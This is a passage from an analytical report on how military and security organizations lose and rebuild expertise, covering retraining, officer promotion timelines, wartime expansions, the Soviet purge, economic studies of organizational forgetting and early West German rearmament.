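The Norwegian trial is the stronger of the two main studies because the researchers planned it in advance and followed each doctor for longer. But it does not disprove the Polish result, because the two studies counted different things and averaging over many months could have hidden a brief loss of skill in Norway. On present evidence, a few months of AI assistance causes experienced doctors either no loss of skill or a moderate one.

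Neither study examined a machine that took over a job completely. The doctors still guided the camera, looked at the screen and decided what to remove, and in Poland they regularly worked without AI. Police officers would get much less practice if software chose whom to watch and machines made the arrests. After a few years they would be more like the reservists, except that many of the newer officers would never have learned the work.

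### Skills without a measured rate of loss

None of these experiments measured how skills hold up under real danger. The experiment with the engineers came closest, since over half of them felt that the exhausting schedule had affected their performance, but fatigue on a training base is milder than the strain of combat. Evans found that combat veterans thought they needed less retraining than other soldiers did, but were much less keen to be sent to a war zone. The soldiers most likely to cope with fear may therefore be among the hardest to persuade to return.

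The experiments also leave out most of what police and intelligence officers do. Shooting, first aid, operating a radio and searching a vehicle resemble the tasks that the army tested. They follow steps that an instructor can demonstrate and check, so former officers could probably recover these skills within days or weeks. The experiments did not measure how quickly people lose or recover the ability to question a suspect, recruit and handle informants, follow someone unnoticed, judge whether a report is true, or sense when a crowd is about to turn violent.

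These skills are hard to test in the same way. The army could list the steps for arming a mine and mark each one right or wrong, but there is no such list for interrogation. An interrogator may not find out for months whether a suspect lied to him, and if he succeeds, it can be hard to tell skill from luck. Intelligence services are also secretive and have little reason to let outsiders test their officers.

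Much of this work also depends on knowledge that goes out of date even if nobody forgets it. A detective who returns to his district after six years may remember every street but not know who sells weapons there now. Retraining cannot teach him this, so he has to learn it again by working in the district, and the people he used to ask may have died, moved away or changed sides.

Asking former officers to rate their own abilities would be a cheap way to start filling the gap. In *Skill Deterioration and Retraining Needs of Navy Individual Ready Reservists*, Hall and Willis used mailed questionnaires to assess lost skills in 16 navy occupations. Self-assessment worked well for the soldiers recalled in 1991, but they had spent years taking tests that showed them how good they were. An interrogator who never learned which of his judgments were wrong would have much less basis for rating himself.

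## How long it takes to produce officers and sergeants

Refresher courses help an army only while it has former officers and sergeants to take them. When too few remain or they are too old, the army has to produce new ones, usually by promoting its own members one step at a time. An American officer takes about 16 years to reach the rank needed to command a battalion. Armies have produced battalion commanders in less than half that time during wars, but they already had experienced people to teach and supervise the newcomers.

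### Promotion from within

An army can rarely hire a battalion commander from outside, the way a business can hire a finance director from a competitor, because no civilian employer trains people to lead several hundred soldiers in combat, and hiring foreigners raises doubts about loyalty. Commanders also need to have done the jobs below their own. Someone who has led a platoon and a company can tell when a subordinate's plan is too demanding for tired soldiers.

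The main exceptions are doctors, dentists, lawyers and chaplains, who learn their professions elsewhere and can enter above the lowest officer rank. The US Army is also most willing to experiment with promotion rules for them. *Army launches 'adaptive promotion model' pilot for officers* (Brown, 2025) reports that the Army chose its medical and dental officers for a trial that drops some of the usual limits on who can compete for promotion.

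For everyone else, the steps take years. In Army Career Tracker's *ACT Career Map* (2025), an infantryman who fires mortars is a sergeant from his fourth to his eighth year and a staff sergeant until his twelfth. He then becomes a sergeant first class, who usually helps a young lieutenant run a platoon. For officers, the Department of Defense's *Commissioned Officer Promotion Reports (COPRs)* (2014) gives the preferred timing of promotion to major, lieutenant colonel and colonel. The figures for captains and generals are older and less authoritative, and come from *Through The Ranks* (2005) in the magazine Government Executive.

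| Post | Usual rank | Years of service | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior sergeant of a platoon | Sergeant first class | 12 to 18 | Army Career Tracker |
| Company commander | Captain | about 4 | Government Executive |
| Battalion commander | Lieutenant colonel | 15 to 17 | Department of Defense |
| Brigade commander | Colonel | 21 to 23 | Department of Defense |
| General | Brigadier general or above | about 30 | Government Executive |

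The officer figures show how long it takes to reach each rank, and officers often take command a year or more later. Many never reach the higher ranks. The Defense Department wants the services to select at least 80 percent of eligible officers for major, 70 percent for lieutenant colonel and 50 percent for colonel. At those minimum rates, only 28 of every 100 captains would become colonels, even if nobody resigned. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Framework for Congressional Management of DOD General and Flag Officers* (2026) lists 279 generals on active duty in the US Army in September 2025.

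### How many lieutenants make a battalion commander

Because officers leave at every stage, an army has to start with far more lieutenants than the number of senior officers it will eventually need. Suppose that it commissions 1,000 lieutenants and loses 8 percent of those remaining each year, the same illustrative rate used earlier for the recallable pool. After 16 years it has

1,000 × 0.92^16 ≈ 263

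officers left. If it needs 500 officers at battalion level on that date, it must commission 500 / 0.263, or about 1,900 lieutenants, now. The result depends heavily on the rate of loss.

| Annual loss | Left after 16 years, per 1,000 | Lieutenants needed now for 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 440 | about 1,140 |
| 8% | 263 | about 1,900 |
| 12% | 129 | about 3,870 |

The calculation assumes that everyone who stays is good enough to promote. If the army selects only 70 percent of those left after 16 years, it needs about 2,700 lieutenants instead of 1,900.

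The guess of 8 percent seems reasonable when checked against US Army figures. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) lists 10,111 second lieutenants and 8,902 lieutenant colonels. Officers spend 18 to 24 months as second lieutenants, so the army was commissioning roughly 5,000 to 6,700 a year. If lieutenant colonels hold that rank for six years on average, about 1,500 officers reached it each year, or 22 to 29 percent of the number entering, compared with 26 percent from the formula. The match is only rough because the army's size has changed and some officers enter at higher ranks.

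An established army needs a much smaller intake than these figures suggest, because it can fill its 500 battalion-level posts from several year groups at once. If officers hold these posts from their sixteenth year of service to their twenty-second, and 8 percent of officers are lost each year, about 390 new lieutenants a year are enough. An army starting from nothing has no earlier year groups, so it has to commission about 1,900 people at once to fill all 500 posts in 16 years. During those 16 years, it has no officers with the usual experience for the posts.

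### How far armies can shorten the wait

The 16 years are partly a matter of policy. The U.S. Code requires an officer to spend only three years as a captain before a board can consider him for major, and another three as a major before it can consider him for lieutenant colonel. In practice, officers spend about twelve years in those two ranks, twice the legal minimum. The timing of sergeants' promotions is flexible too. The Rhode Island National Guard considers staff sergeants for promotion to sergeant first class after eight years' service, four years earlier than the regular army's career map shows.

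Promotion times also vary with an armed service's need for people. American airmen reached the two grades above staff sergeant about four years sooner in 2005 than in 2000, according to *Air Force, Navy catch up in rank advances* (Philpott, 2006). But faster promotion can leave people in posts they have not yet trained for. The US Army had been promoting soldiers before they completed the required courses, and in 2024 its senior sergeant, Michael Weimer, wrote that about half of monthly sergeants' promotions over the previous two years had been temporary (Stars and Stripes, 2024). The Army responded by moving the requirements one rank later. The Air Force, by contrast, reduced promotions in 2022 to rebuild experience among its NCOs, according to its Air Education and Training Command.

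The US Army War College's *The Myths of Army Expansibility* (2014) describes how the US Army grew during the Second World War, from some 200,000 soldiers in 1939 to more than eight million in 1945. The army had only about 14,000 regular officers at the start and nearly 900,000 officers of all kinds by the end. Most of the new lieutenants came from officer candidate schools, whose courses lasted three to four months.

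Promotion sped up at every level. Creighton Abrams, later the army's chief of staff, was commanding a tank battalion by 1943, seven years after graduating from West Point. James Gavin took over an airborne division in 1944, fifteen years after receiving his commission. Both were gifted officers who succeeded, so their careers don't show how the average officer would have done if promoted that quickly.

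Much of the apparent speed came from experience the army already had. Dwight Eisenhower, for example, rose from lieutenant colonel to four-star general in about two years, between 1941 and 1943, but he had been an officer since 1915, had attended the army's staff college and had worked for its most senior generals. The army also had more than 100,000 reserve officers, a part-time National Guard, and schools that had kept teaching staff work through two decades of small budgets.

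Even with these advantages, the army took time to become useful. The draft began in the autumn of 1940, but American troops did not land in North Africa until November 1942. Their first large battle against German forces, at Kasserine Pass in Tunisia the following February, was a serious defeat.

Germany expanded its army from an even smaller base. The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited it to 100,000 men, including at most 4,000 officers. To stop Germany from building up a trained reserve by passing large numbers of men through the ranks, the treaty made officers serve for 25 years and other soldiers for 12. As an unintended result, almost everyone in the small army became a long-serving professional. Its commander in the early 1920s, Hans von Seeckt, had them trained for posts above their own, so many privates could later serve as sergeants and many captains could command battalions.

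Adolf Hitler brought back conscription in March 1935. By September 1939 the mobilized army had about 3.7 million men, proportionally almost as much growth as the American army would later see. Its corps of career officers grew from 4,000 to more than 20,000. The army promoted sergeants, took in officers from the militarized police, absorbed the Austrian army in 1938 and called back veterans of the First World War. Those veterans were still young enough to serve, since a lieutenant who was 22 in 1918 was only 39 in 1935.

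The new German army beat Poland in five weeks, but its high command was dissatisfied. According to the historian Williamson Murray, the high command reported poor infantry discipline and weak junior leadership, especially in reserve divisions, and the army spent the following winter retraining. It had time to do so because neither France nor Britain attacked in strength.

In both countries, the lower ranks grew within months and the middle ranks within a few years, but the people who trained them and commanded the largest formations had started their careers long before. Wartime experience therefore shows that an army can produce a battalion commander in less than 16 years, but not how fast it can do so without experienced people above him.

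### A plan to regrow the US Army in five years

RAND has modeled a more modest expansion under present-day conditions, without a draft. In 2014 the US Army was preparing to cut its full-time force to 450,000 soldiers, or to 420,000 if Congress reduced spending further. Nataraj, Markel and colleagues examined whether the Army could recover its 2009 capacity within five years after such cuts (*Evaluating the Army's Ability to Regenerate*, 2017).

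The U.S. Army would have had to expand its active force to between 570,000 and 580,000 soldiers, somewhat more than in 2009, to make up for cuts to its part-time forces. *Assessing the Army's Ability to Regenerate Its Active Component End Strength* (2017) estimates that this meant adding about 95,000 enlisted soldiers from the larger of two starting sizes, or 127,000 from the smaller.

In the model, the government decides to expand the army as soon as a war begins. The army spends the first year getting permission, hiring recruiters and buying advertising. Extra recruits arrive in the second, third and fourth years. Recruiting each group and training its soldiers individually takes about a year, and training them together in their new units takes another. The first additional units are therefore ready at the end of the third year and the last at the end of the fifth.

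Whether enough people join depends on the economy. The table shows how many enlisted soldiers the army would still lack after five years if it used bonuses, advertising and more recruiters but kept its stricter entry standards.

| Full-time soldiers at the start | 8% unemployment | 6.5% unemployment | 5% unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450,000 | 1,334 | 15,236 | 30,688 |
| 420,000 | 25,578 | 39,975 | 54,620 |

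Looser standards eliminate the shortage in every case. The army would accept more recruits with low test scores or no high school diploma, give twice as many exemptions for things like criminal records, and take in 10,000 former service members a year. With the lower starting point and average unemployment, these changes raise the annual intake from about 81,000 to nearly 104,000. The army had not taken in that many for years, although it once commonly took in more than 120,000.

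An army with more recruits needs more sergeants, and in the model it gets them by promoting people sooner. In the expansion from 420,000 with strict standards and average unemployment, the average sergeant's length of service falls from 6.6 years to a low of 5.3. For staff sergeants it falls from 10.2 to 7.8 years, and for sergeants first class from 16.2 to 14.7. With looser standards, the average for sergeants falls to 4.5 years. The army would fill the posts, but its less experienced sergeants would have to lead more recruits, who would also be harder to train.

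Nataraj and colleagues tested one remedy, keeping extra mid-level leaders in peacetime to lead new units later. It made only a small difference to average experience over five years, and the army would have to pay these leaders for as long as peace lasted. The remedy could matter more in a faster expansion, which leaves less time to promote replacements.

The plan carries other risks. Part-time soldiers would have to fill the gap while the full-time army grew from 420,000. If the war needed the full force at once, part-time soldiers would spend one year mobilized for every 1.6 years at home during the first three years. Congress objected when the ratio was about one to three during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. The model also assumes that contractors can work safely near the fighting and that soldiers are interchangeable, so a radar repairman counts as a replacement for a tank crewman.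 The team thought the army probably could not expand in time for a sudden, intense war in Korea or the Baltic states.

The model leaves out officers, which is its largest gap for estimating how fast a dismantled army could recover. The team concentrated on enlisted recruits because earlier research had identified them as one of the tightest limits on growth. In Iraq, however, recruits were plentiful and experienced officers were scarce. The difference makes sense because the US Army in the model needs to grow by only 27 to 38 percent and starts with a full set of majors and colonels.

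### Skeptics and optimists

The War College's historians doubt that the American army could repeat its past expansions, which they argue depended on a draft, a large training system and spare industrial capacity. All of these have since disappeared or shrunk. Even with them, the army repeatedly struggled to find senior and mid-level leaders for new units. In the Second World War it took cadres from existing divisions, but this caused other problems, and the historians think it might no longer be practical with a smaller army.

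They also note that armies lose capacity quickly after a war. By 1950 the U.S. Army had shrunk from eight million to 591,000, and it was badly unprepared for the Korean War, which began that June. During the Vietnam War it grew from 969,000 to 1.57 million, mostly with draftees led by regulars. But soldiers rotated through Vietnam individually on one-year tours, so units elsewhere constantly lost people to replace them.

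Paul Larson, an American colonel, and Andrew Hill, who taught strategy at the same college, are more hopeful. In an essay for the college's online journal, War Room, they complain that American commanders now assume it will take years to expand the army, when earlier commanders expected to do it in months. They suspect that some leaders prefer it that way, since an army that could grow quickly would give Congress a reason to cut its peacetime size.

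Larson and Hill think simulators and other technology could speed up training, but their main proposal is to build a reserve of people who already have some training. The US Army would take in extra recruits for 12 or 13 months of full-time service, then keep them on call for perhaps ten years, with annual refresher training and a small payment. These reservists would get more practice than members of the existing Individual Ready Reserve. The army called up only 4 percent of that reserve's members for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

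Larson and Hill disagree with the historians mainly about the lower ranks. They accept that new units are useless without experienced officers and senior sergeants, and their reservists would join understaffed units whose leaders were already in place. Their plan could fill the lower ranks much faster, but it relies on a peacetime army to produce the leaders.

The next obstacle may be training whole formations. *Expandability of the 21st Century Army* (Dewar, Bankes and colleagues, 2000) identified advanced training for brigades and divisions as the first bottleneck in an expansion, ahead of equipment production. This training requires experienced staffs, which consist largely of majors and colonels.

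### The Soviet purge of 1937 and 1938

Joseph Stalin removed much of the Soviet army's leadership but left the army itself in place. His political police arrested Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky, the army's leading military thinker, in May 1937 and shot him the next month. By the end of 1938 the purge had removed three of the five marshals, 13 of 15 army commanders, 50 of 57 corps commanders and 154 of 186 division commanders.

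Soviet records have lowered historians' estimate of the share of all officers whom Stalin removed, which was once between a quarter and a half. Roger Reese, an American historian of the Red Army, counts 34,301 army, air force and political officers whom the authorities arrested or dismissed after expelling them from the Communist Party. By May 1940 they had reinstated 11,596, about a third. By his figures, the purge permanently removed less than 8 percent of army officers in each of the two years.

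Reinstatement was possible because the Red Army still existed, with ranks to restore and units that needed commanders. Many of the dismissed officers were also alive and easy to find, some of them in prison. Konstantin Rokossovsky, a corps commander arrested in 1937, was released in March 1940, received another corps within months and later led some of the army's largest operations. But Stalin had executed many of the officers with the most experience of commanding large formations.

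The Red Army's next major war began in November 1939, when it invaded Finland with far more men and tanks than the Finns had. Its first attacks failed with heavy losses. It reorganized, practiced attacking fortifications and broke through in February 1940. In the whole war, it lost about 127,000 dead and missing, compared with some 26,000 Finnish dead. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941, and by the end of the year the Red Army had lost around three million men killed, captured or missing.

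Robert Conquest, in *The Great Terror*, and John Erickson, in *The Soviet High Command*, gave the purge much of the blame for these disasters. Reese puts more weight on the army's rapid growth, from about 1.5 million people in 1938 to roughly five million by June 1941. He argues that this growth would have caused a severe shortage of trained officers even without a purge. By the summer of 1941, about three quarters of officers had been in their posts for less than a year. David Glantz, in *Stumbling Colossus*, treats the purge and the expansion as two of several causes, along with poor training, an unfinished reorganization and Stalin's refusal to believe an attack was coming.

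The numbers support Reese on junior officers. By his figures, the officer corps grew from 144,300 in 1937 to 282,300 in 1939, an increase of 138,000. The purge permanently removed about 22,700 people, so growth created roughly six times as many vacancies as the purge. Promotion and short courses could fill most junior posts, though not well.

The purge mattered much more at the top, where it removed four fifths of the division commanders. Their replacements had often been leading battalions or regiments a year or two earlier. The purge also did damage that dismissal counts don't measure, because officers who had seen their superiors shot had good reason to avoid acting without orders. Yet the Red Army defeated Japanese forces at Khalkhin Gol in Mongolia in August 1939, under Georgy Zhukov, so the purge had not made competent command impossible. Forests, fortifications and a careless plan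 of attack also contributed to the army's losses in Finland.

The Red Army recovered, and by 1943 it was winning large offensives. It learned while fighting, and lost lives and territory on a scale that few states could have survived.

### Experienced people and recruits

The number of experienced people sets a rough limit on how many recruits an army can absorb at once. The American divisions of 1942 started with about one experienced person for every ten newcomers. A professional army today has a much higher share of leaders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) shows that about 171,000 of the US Army's 354,000 enlisted soldiers held the rank of sergeant or above in March 2025, almost one for every junior soldier. A quarter of those leaders could provide the enlisted cadres for 36 divisions on the 1942 pattern. Modern equipment probably requires a higher share of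 experienced people, which would reduce the number of divisions.

An army can use these people in two ways. It can split a trained unit in half and fill both halves with recruits, which is quick but replaces one ready unit with two unready ones. Or it can maintain cadre units, which have leaders but few soldiers, and fill them when war comes. Larson and Hill prefer cadre units, though they admit officers tend to find serving in them dull and demoralizing. They suggest giving them useful peacetime work, such as training foreign armies.

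A country that has dissolved its army needs an initial group of leaders before it can use either method. West Germany turned to former Wehrmacht officers after 1955. Iraq recalled Saddam's officers, but more than a quarter of its officer posts were still empty after five years. Without such veterans, a government has to borrow foreign commanders or promote people who have never served under an experienced one. If they advanced as quickly as Abrams did, its first home-trained battalion commanders would be ready after about seven years, but Abrams had the advantage of learning in an army full of experienced soldiers.

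## How organizations forget what was never written down

An army can keep or recall enough officers and still lose know-how, because some of it depends on who works with whom, what habits they share and whom they know outside the force. *Organizational forgetting* is the loss of this know-how, measured by falling performance. Economists have estimated how fast it happens in shipyards, aircraft factories and ambulance companies, where they can count what people produce and how long it takes. No study measures a forgetting rate for an army or a secret police force, so applying these estimates to either is an analogy.

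### How researchers measure forgetting

The usual method treats experience as a stock that grows with work and shrinks with time. Let K(t) be a shipyard's experience at the end of month t, q(t) the number of ships it finished that month, and λ (lambda) the share of old experience that survives from one month to the next. Then

K(t) = λK(t − 1) + q(t)

Suppose a shipyard starts the month with experience worth 100 ships, keeps 96 percent of it and builds two more ships. It ends the month with experience worth 98. If it continues to build two ships a month, its experience eventually settles at 50 ships' worth, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. In the older learning-curve model, λ, the share of experience kept each month, is 1, so a ship built ten years ago adds as much to present skill as one built last week.

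Researchers can't observe K directly, but they know how many hours of labor each ship took. They assume that the hours fall by a fixed percentage whenever experience doubles, then look for the value of λ that best fits the actual hours. This works only if output has gone up and down. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, points out that with steady production the same figures might fit either 20 percent learning with no forgetting or 25 percent learning with 5 percent forgetting.

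Small differences in the monthly rate of loss become large over a year. An organization that loses 4 percent of its experience a month has 61 percent left after a year (0.96^12) and loses half of it in about 17 months. One that loses 25 percent a month has about 3 percent left after a year and loses half in under two and a half months.

### Ships, airliners and ambulances

The 25 percent figure comes from a 1990 study by Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple of the Liberty ships, cargo vessels that the United States mass-produced during the Second World War. The ships suited the method because sixteen yards built some 2,580 of one type, and the yards opened at different times. The hours needed per ship fell by more than half from the end of 1941 to the end of 1944. Using data from 13 yards, the three researchers concluded that only 3.2 percent of a yard's knowledge would remain after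 a year, according to Bongers (2017), in *Learning and forgetting in the jet fighter aircraft industry*. They found no evidence that hiring and firing explained the loss, which is puzzling if the knowledge left with the workers.

Benkard studied the L-1011, an airliner that Lockheed built from 1970 to 1984, using the company's count of labor hours for 238 of the 250 aircraft. Demand was erratic, and output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year. The hours per plane fell to 226,000 for the 112th, about a sixth of what the first had needed, then rose to a second peak with the 181st in March 1980. A model without forgetting cannot explain why Lockheed needed more labor for a plane after building 180 than after building 111. A model in which the company lost 4 percent of its experience a month fits both the fall and the rise.

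Benkard considered other explanations for the second peak in hours per plane. A strike in late 1977 is an unlikely cause, because production was already low and the peak came more than two years later. If Lockheed had kept idle workers on the payroll, hours per plane should have peaked when output was lowest, but they peaked as output recovered.

The more likely cause was turnover. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell and often could not rehire them. Its union contract also gave senior workers a claim on other jobs, so filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into unfamiliar work. Lockheed could thus lose experience at a task even when the person who had it still worked there.

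Performance does not fall by the same percentage as experience. In Benkard's estimates, labor hours per plane are proportional to experience raised to the power −0.63. If Lockheed had stopped production for a year and kept 61 percent of its experience, the next plane would have needed about 36 percent more labor (0.61^−0.63 ≈ 1.36), and after a two-year stop about 85 percent more. Lockheed could still have built airliners, but more slowly and at greater expense.

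Neither study could separate the knowledge lost when workers left from the skills that faded among those who stayed. David and Brachet (2011) were able to separate them in *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* because their records identified the paramedic on every ambulance call for an injured patient in Mississippi. They measured performance by the time from the alert to arrival at the hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Dispatchers sent the nearest available ambulance, so experienced crews could not choose easier patients.

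The ambulance companies kept about 70 percent of their experience from one quarter to the next, which leaves roughly 24 percent after a year. They kept 77 percent a quarter of the experience of paramedics who were still employed, but only 37 percent for those who had left, or about 2 percent after a year. David and Brachet calculate that when a novice replaces an average paramedic, turnover accounts for 62 percent of the forgetting and individual skill decay for the other 38 percent.

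The figure for departed paramedics is the closest match to a dissolved force, where everyone leaves, but it may overstate how much such a force would retain. Whatever the companies retained presumably survived in routines and in colleagues who had worked with the people who left, and a dissolution scatters those colleagues too. But the figure measures what the company kept, and a former paramedic takes much of his own skill with him and could bring it back.

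The effect on patients was also modest, as a 50 percent increase in a paramedic's experience shortened a call by about 40 seconds. Rapid forgetting does the most harm in work where experience greatly affects the result.

### Doubts about the estimates

Peter Thompson went back to the shipyards' original records in the American National Archives, which let him allow for changes in the mix of ships that the yards were building. *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) reports rates of forgetting that are much smaller than the earlier estimates and "may well be zero". His earlier study of the same program, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (Thompson, 2001), had already shown that estimates of learning changed once he included investment in equipment, and that the yards had gained some of their speed by building worse ships. When a model leaves out such changes,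 their effects can look like learning or forgetting.

*The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, an essay on a 2025 book by the physicist César Hidalgo, quotes Hidalgo, who puts Thompson's rate at 3 to 6 percent a month and concludes that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is true at 6 percent, but at 3 percent it would take almost two years.

| Organization | Source | Estimated loss | Left after a year | Half-life |
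|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shipyards | Argote, Beckman and Epple | 25% a month | 3% | 2.4 months |
| Shipyards, revised | Thompson, as quoted by Hidalgo | 3% to 6% a month, possibly zero | 48% to 69%, possibly all | 11 to 23 months, possibly none |
| Airliner factory | Benkard | 4% a month | 61% | 17 months |
| Ambulance companies | David and Brachet | 30% a quarter | 24% | 6 months |

The airliner estimate also has critics. Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012) argue in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* that missing data can produce large but spurious rates of forgetting. Two of them had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, where they analyzed the costs of another airliner, the MD-80. Clement (2011) recounts in *Is forgetting a problem?* that they compared production costs before and after strikes at both companies. Costs rose slightly around each strike and then quickly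 returned to normal.

They also built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages and the number of airliners grounded for maintenance. They counted grounded airliners because airlines sometimes asked for parts from unfinished planes. The model explained why costs rose while output was growing, without any organizational forgetting. The same approach reduced the apparent role of forgetting at Lockheed, although they had to use a substitute for missing data on parts shortages there.

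The two explanations are hard to separate because a factory that expands quickly tends to run short of parts while it is taking on untrained workers. The evidence from strikes is clearer, but it concerns a short pause. Managers and supervisors kept the production lines running, and the strikers returned to their old jobs. An army confined to barracks for three months would be in a similar position, but the members of a dissolved army have no organization to return to.

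Some of the highest estimates of forgetting should carry little weight. Bongers studied three American fighter aircraft and estimated that the makers of the F-22 and F-35 lost all their experience within a year, while the maker of the Super Hornet kept about 7 percent. The analysis had only ten yearly prices for the F-22 and nine for the F-35, and the margins of error for both were too wide to distinguish total forgetting from none. The Super Hornet estimate is more precise, but if almost nothing survives from previous years, "experience" is just the number of planes ordered that year. The result could therefore mean only that larger orders cost less per plane. Bongers's own figures support this explanation, since a model with order size and no forgetting fits the Super Hornet's prices slightly better.

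For manufacturing, a knowledge loss of a few percent a month is easier to defend than one of 25 percent, and the loss may be zero. Ambulance companies, which have the most detailed records of all, seem to forget faster. They depend on the people in the vehicle, as a police force depends on the officer in the street, whereas a factory can store some of its knowledge in tools and layout. Bongers cites a study of a car assembly plant by Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson, who found that workers helped the plant learn but most of the knowledge did not stay with the workers.

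### When the work stops altogether

Most of these organizations lost knowledge while they were still operating. Nuclear weapons programs, which depend heavily on tacit knowledge, offer some evidence about what happens when work stops for years.

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be partly "uninvented", drawing on interviews with weapon designers and the history of efforts to build the bomb. The designers had physics textbooks and powerful computer programs, but the programs simplified what happens in an explosion. Designers learned how far to trust the predictions by comparing them with nuclear tests and by working beside older designers. Once tests ended and those designers retired, their successors would have the programs without knowing how far to trust them.

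The Soviet Union and Britain each took longer to build an atomic bomb than the Manhattan Project, the American wartime program, which took about three years. The Soviet Union needed four years after the war, even though the spy Klaus Fuchs had given it a detailed description of the American bomb. Britain took more than five, although some of its scientists had worked on the American bomb at Los Alamos. These delays are only rough evidence that written designs leave out necessary know-how, because both countries also had to build reactors and plants to produce plutonium, with less money than the Americans had.

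Even so, people reinventing the bomb would know that it could work, which the first designers did not, and they would have much better computers. They would therefore probably succeed sooner than people starting from nothing, though later than people with a working laboratory.

Fogbank, a material that the United States struggled to remake when it refurbished the W76 warhead, shows the difficulty on a smaller scale. The original plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, stopped making it in 1989. By 2000 the nuclear weapons agency had identified Fogbank as one of the main risks to the refurbishment program. It built a new plant, but the material did not come out right at first, and the agency completed the first refurbished warhead only in 2008. Forgetting caused only part of the extra cost and delay, as GAO also faulted the agency for not following its own plan to manage the risk.

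In 2009 the Los Alamos laboratory's *Nuclear Weapons Journal* explained what had gone wrong. One of Fogbank's ingredients had originally contained an essential impurity, which the modern process removed. The people who made Fogbank in the 1970s and 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so they could not have written it down or told an interviewer before they retired. The old plant had produced good material because its suppliers and methods happened to be right.

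An organization can therefore depend on knowledge that none of its members has. Recalling every former worker would not have been enough to solve the problem, because chemists also had to compare old and new material. The Americans solved it about nineteen years after production stopped, using surviving samples, some records, a few experienced people and plenty of money.

### What a security force would forget

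Economists could not easily repeat the shipyard studies with an army or a secret police force. They can count the ships a yard builds, but not the plots that a secret police force deters. An army's performance also depends on its enemy, which may have become stronger or weaker since the last battle. The shipyard studies can suggest which kinds of knowledge are most easily lost, but not how quickly a security institution would lose them.

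Informant networks are probably the most fragile. As with the ambulance companies, most of the experience belongs to individuals, and the organization loses it when they leave. But a network can also collapse even if its handlers remember everything, because an informant who loses his protection may flee, stop talking or offer his services to the other side.

**Knowledge of local power holders** includes which tribal leader can end a feud, which merchant pays an armed group and which mayor takes orders from someone else. It goes out of date faster the more the society is changing. Dissolving a force can speed this up, because it removes officers and officials who held local power. In Iraq, the purge of the Baath Party did the same on a larger scale. A returning officer who relied on outdated knowledge might then be worse off than a newcomer.

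**Staff planning** is easier to preserve on paper. An army can keep its manuals, standard formats for orders and plans for past operations, and new officers can learn from them. But a manual cannot teach them how long a colleague's estimate usually takes or when to doubt it, and a headquarters whose members know these things works faster. *Organizational Memory Loss*, an essay on how workplaces forget, cites suggestive evidence from civilian government, a 2025 study of information technology projects at 94 American federal agencies that found employee turnover significantly disrupted results. Iraq's new defense ministry had a harder task because it started with neither experienced staff nor a record of how such a ministry should work.

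Logistics comes closest to factory work, so the manufacturing studies are most useful here. Mechanics repeat the same tasks, and managers can count repaired trucks and delivered fuel. Much of the knowledge, such as parts lists, maintenance schedules and the distances between depots, is easy to record. But the knowledge also depends on the equipment. Benkard found that only about 70 percent of Lockheed's experience carried over to a version of the L-1011 with a shorter fuselage, and that the first plane of the new version took about 25 percent more labor than another of the old type would have. An army that a foreign patron re-equips with different vehicles would probably lose more of its experience than Lockheed did, even if all its old mechanics came back.

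An army's suppliers can forget too. *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?* examines 2,732 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers of a car manufacturer and finds that forgetting affected the gains from them. A firm that used to overhaul an army's engines may therefore no longer do it well when the army is rebuilt.

Trust between units is the hardest kind of unwritten knowledge to preserve. Infantry advancing behind artillery fire must trust the gunners to lift it in time, and a battalion holding a road must trust its neighbor not to withdraw without warning. This trust usually depends on particular commanders and on what happened last time. It can last for years if the same people stay together, but one betrayal can quickly end it. None of the studies of organizational forgetting measures anything like it. Recalling whole units would preserve some of it,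 but recalling soldiers individually and mixing them with strangers would preserve very little.

### What archives can preserve

Archives preserve facts that someone had a reason to write down, such as names, ranks, addresses, maps, equipment lists, regulations and past orders. A government with these records can find former members more quickly and avoid repeating work, but it also needs people who know how far to trust the records. In Iraq, the people who built the new personnel database hid some of its most sensitive entries. Secret police archives can also be unreliable, because an officer with a quota of reports may have exaggerated what a source told him or invented the source.

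Preserving an archive can even make a network harder to revive. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, left behind more than 100 kilometers of files, and after 1990 the authorities and ordinary citizens used them to identify thousands of its informants. Once exposed, these people were no longer useful as informants. Anyone a later service tried to recruit also had reason to wonder who might one day read their file.

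Software can preserve some procedures more reliably than paper. Gerlach and Lange (2026) argue in *Fading Memories* that traditional rule-based technology counters forgetting because it stores knowledge in a stable form, whereas machine learning creates new risks because its predictions depend on historical data. A program that calculates a brigade's fuel needs will still be useful after a five-year gap if the brigade has the same vehicles. A model trained on old reports about who controls a district may be wrong as soon as the district changes hands, and a service without experienced officers might not notice the error.

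Tacit knowledge survives more reliably when people keep using it and teaching it. Builders have long reconstructed the Ise shrine in Japan every 20 years, partly for religious reasons and partly to pass their techniques to the next generation. An army can do something similar by regularly calling up its reserve headquarters to plan and supply a real exercise. It would have to do so more often than every 20 years, since many officers would otherwise retire before they could practice a second time.

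## Rebuilding with the old officers: West Germany and Japan

The Allies dissolved the German and Japanese armed forces after defeating both countries in 1945, and West Germany and Japan later rebuilt with officers from the old forces. Japan began in 1950 and tried to do without its former career officers, but started readmitting them about a year later, in 1951. West Germany did not enlist its first soldiers until late 1955, so its experience shows more clearly how a long gap affects an officer corps.

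### From surrender to the first 101 volunteers

The Wehrmacht, Nazi Germany's armed forces, surrendered in May 1945. The occupying powers formally dissolved it in August 1946, according to HistoryNet. Planning for a successor became urgent when North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950. That October, former Wehrmacht officers met at Himmerod Abbey at the request of Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor. They proposed twelve army divisions and a total strength of 500,000. Adenauer put Theodor Blank, a member of parliament, in charge of a planning office that later became the defense ministry. In 1951 the government created the Federal Border Guard, a paramilitary police force that later supplied some of the new army's officers.

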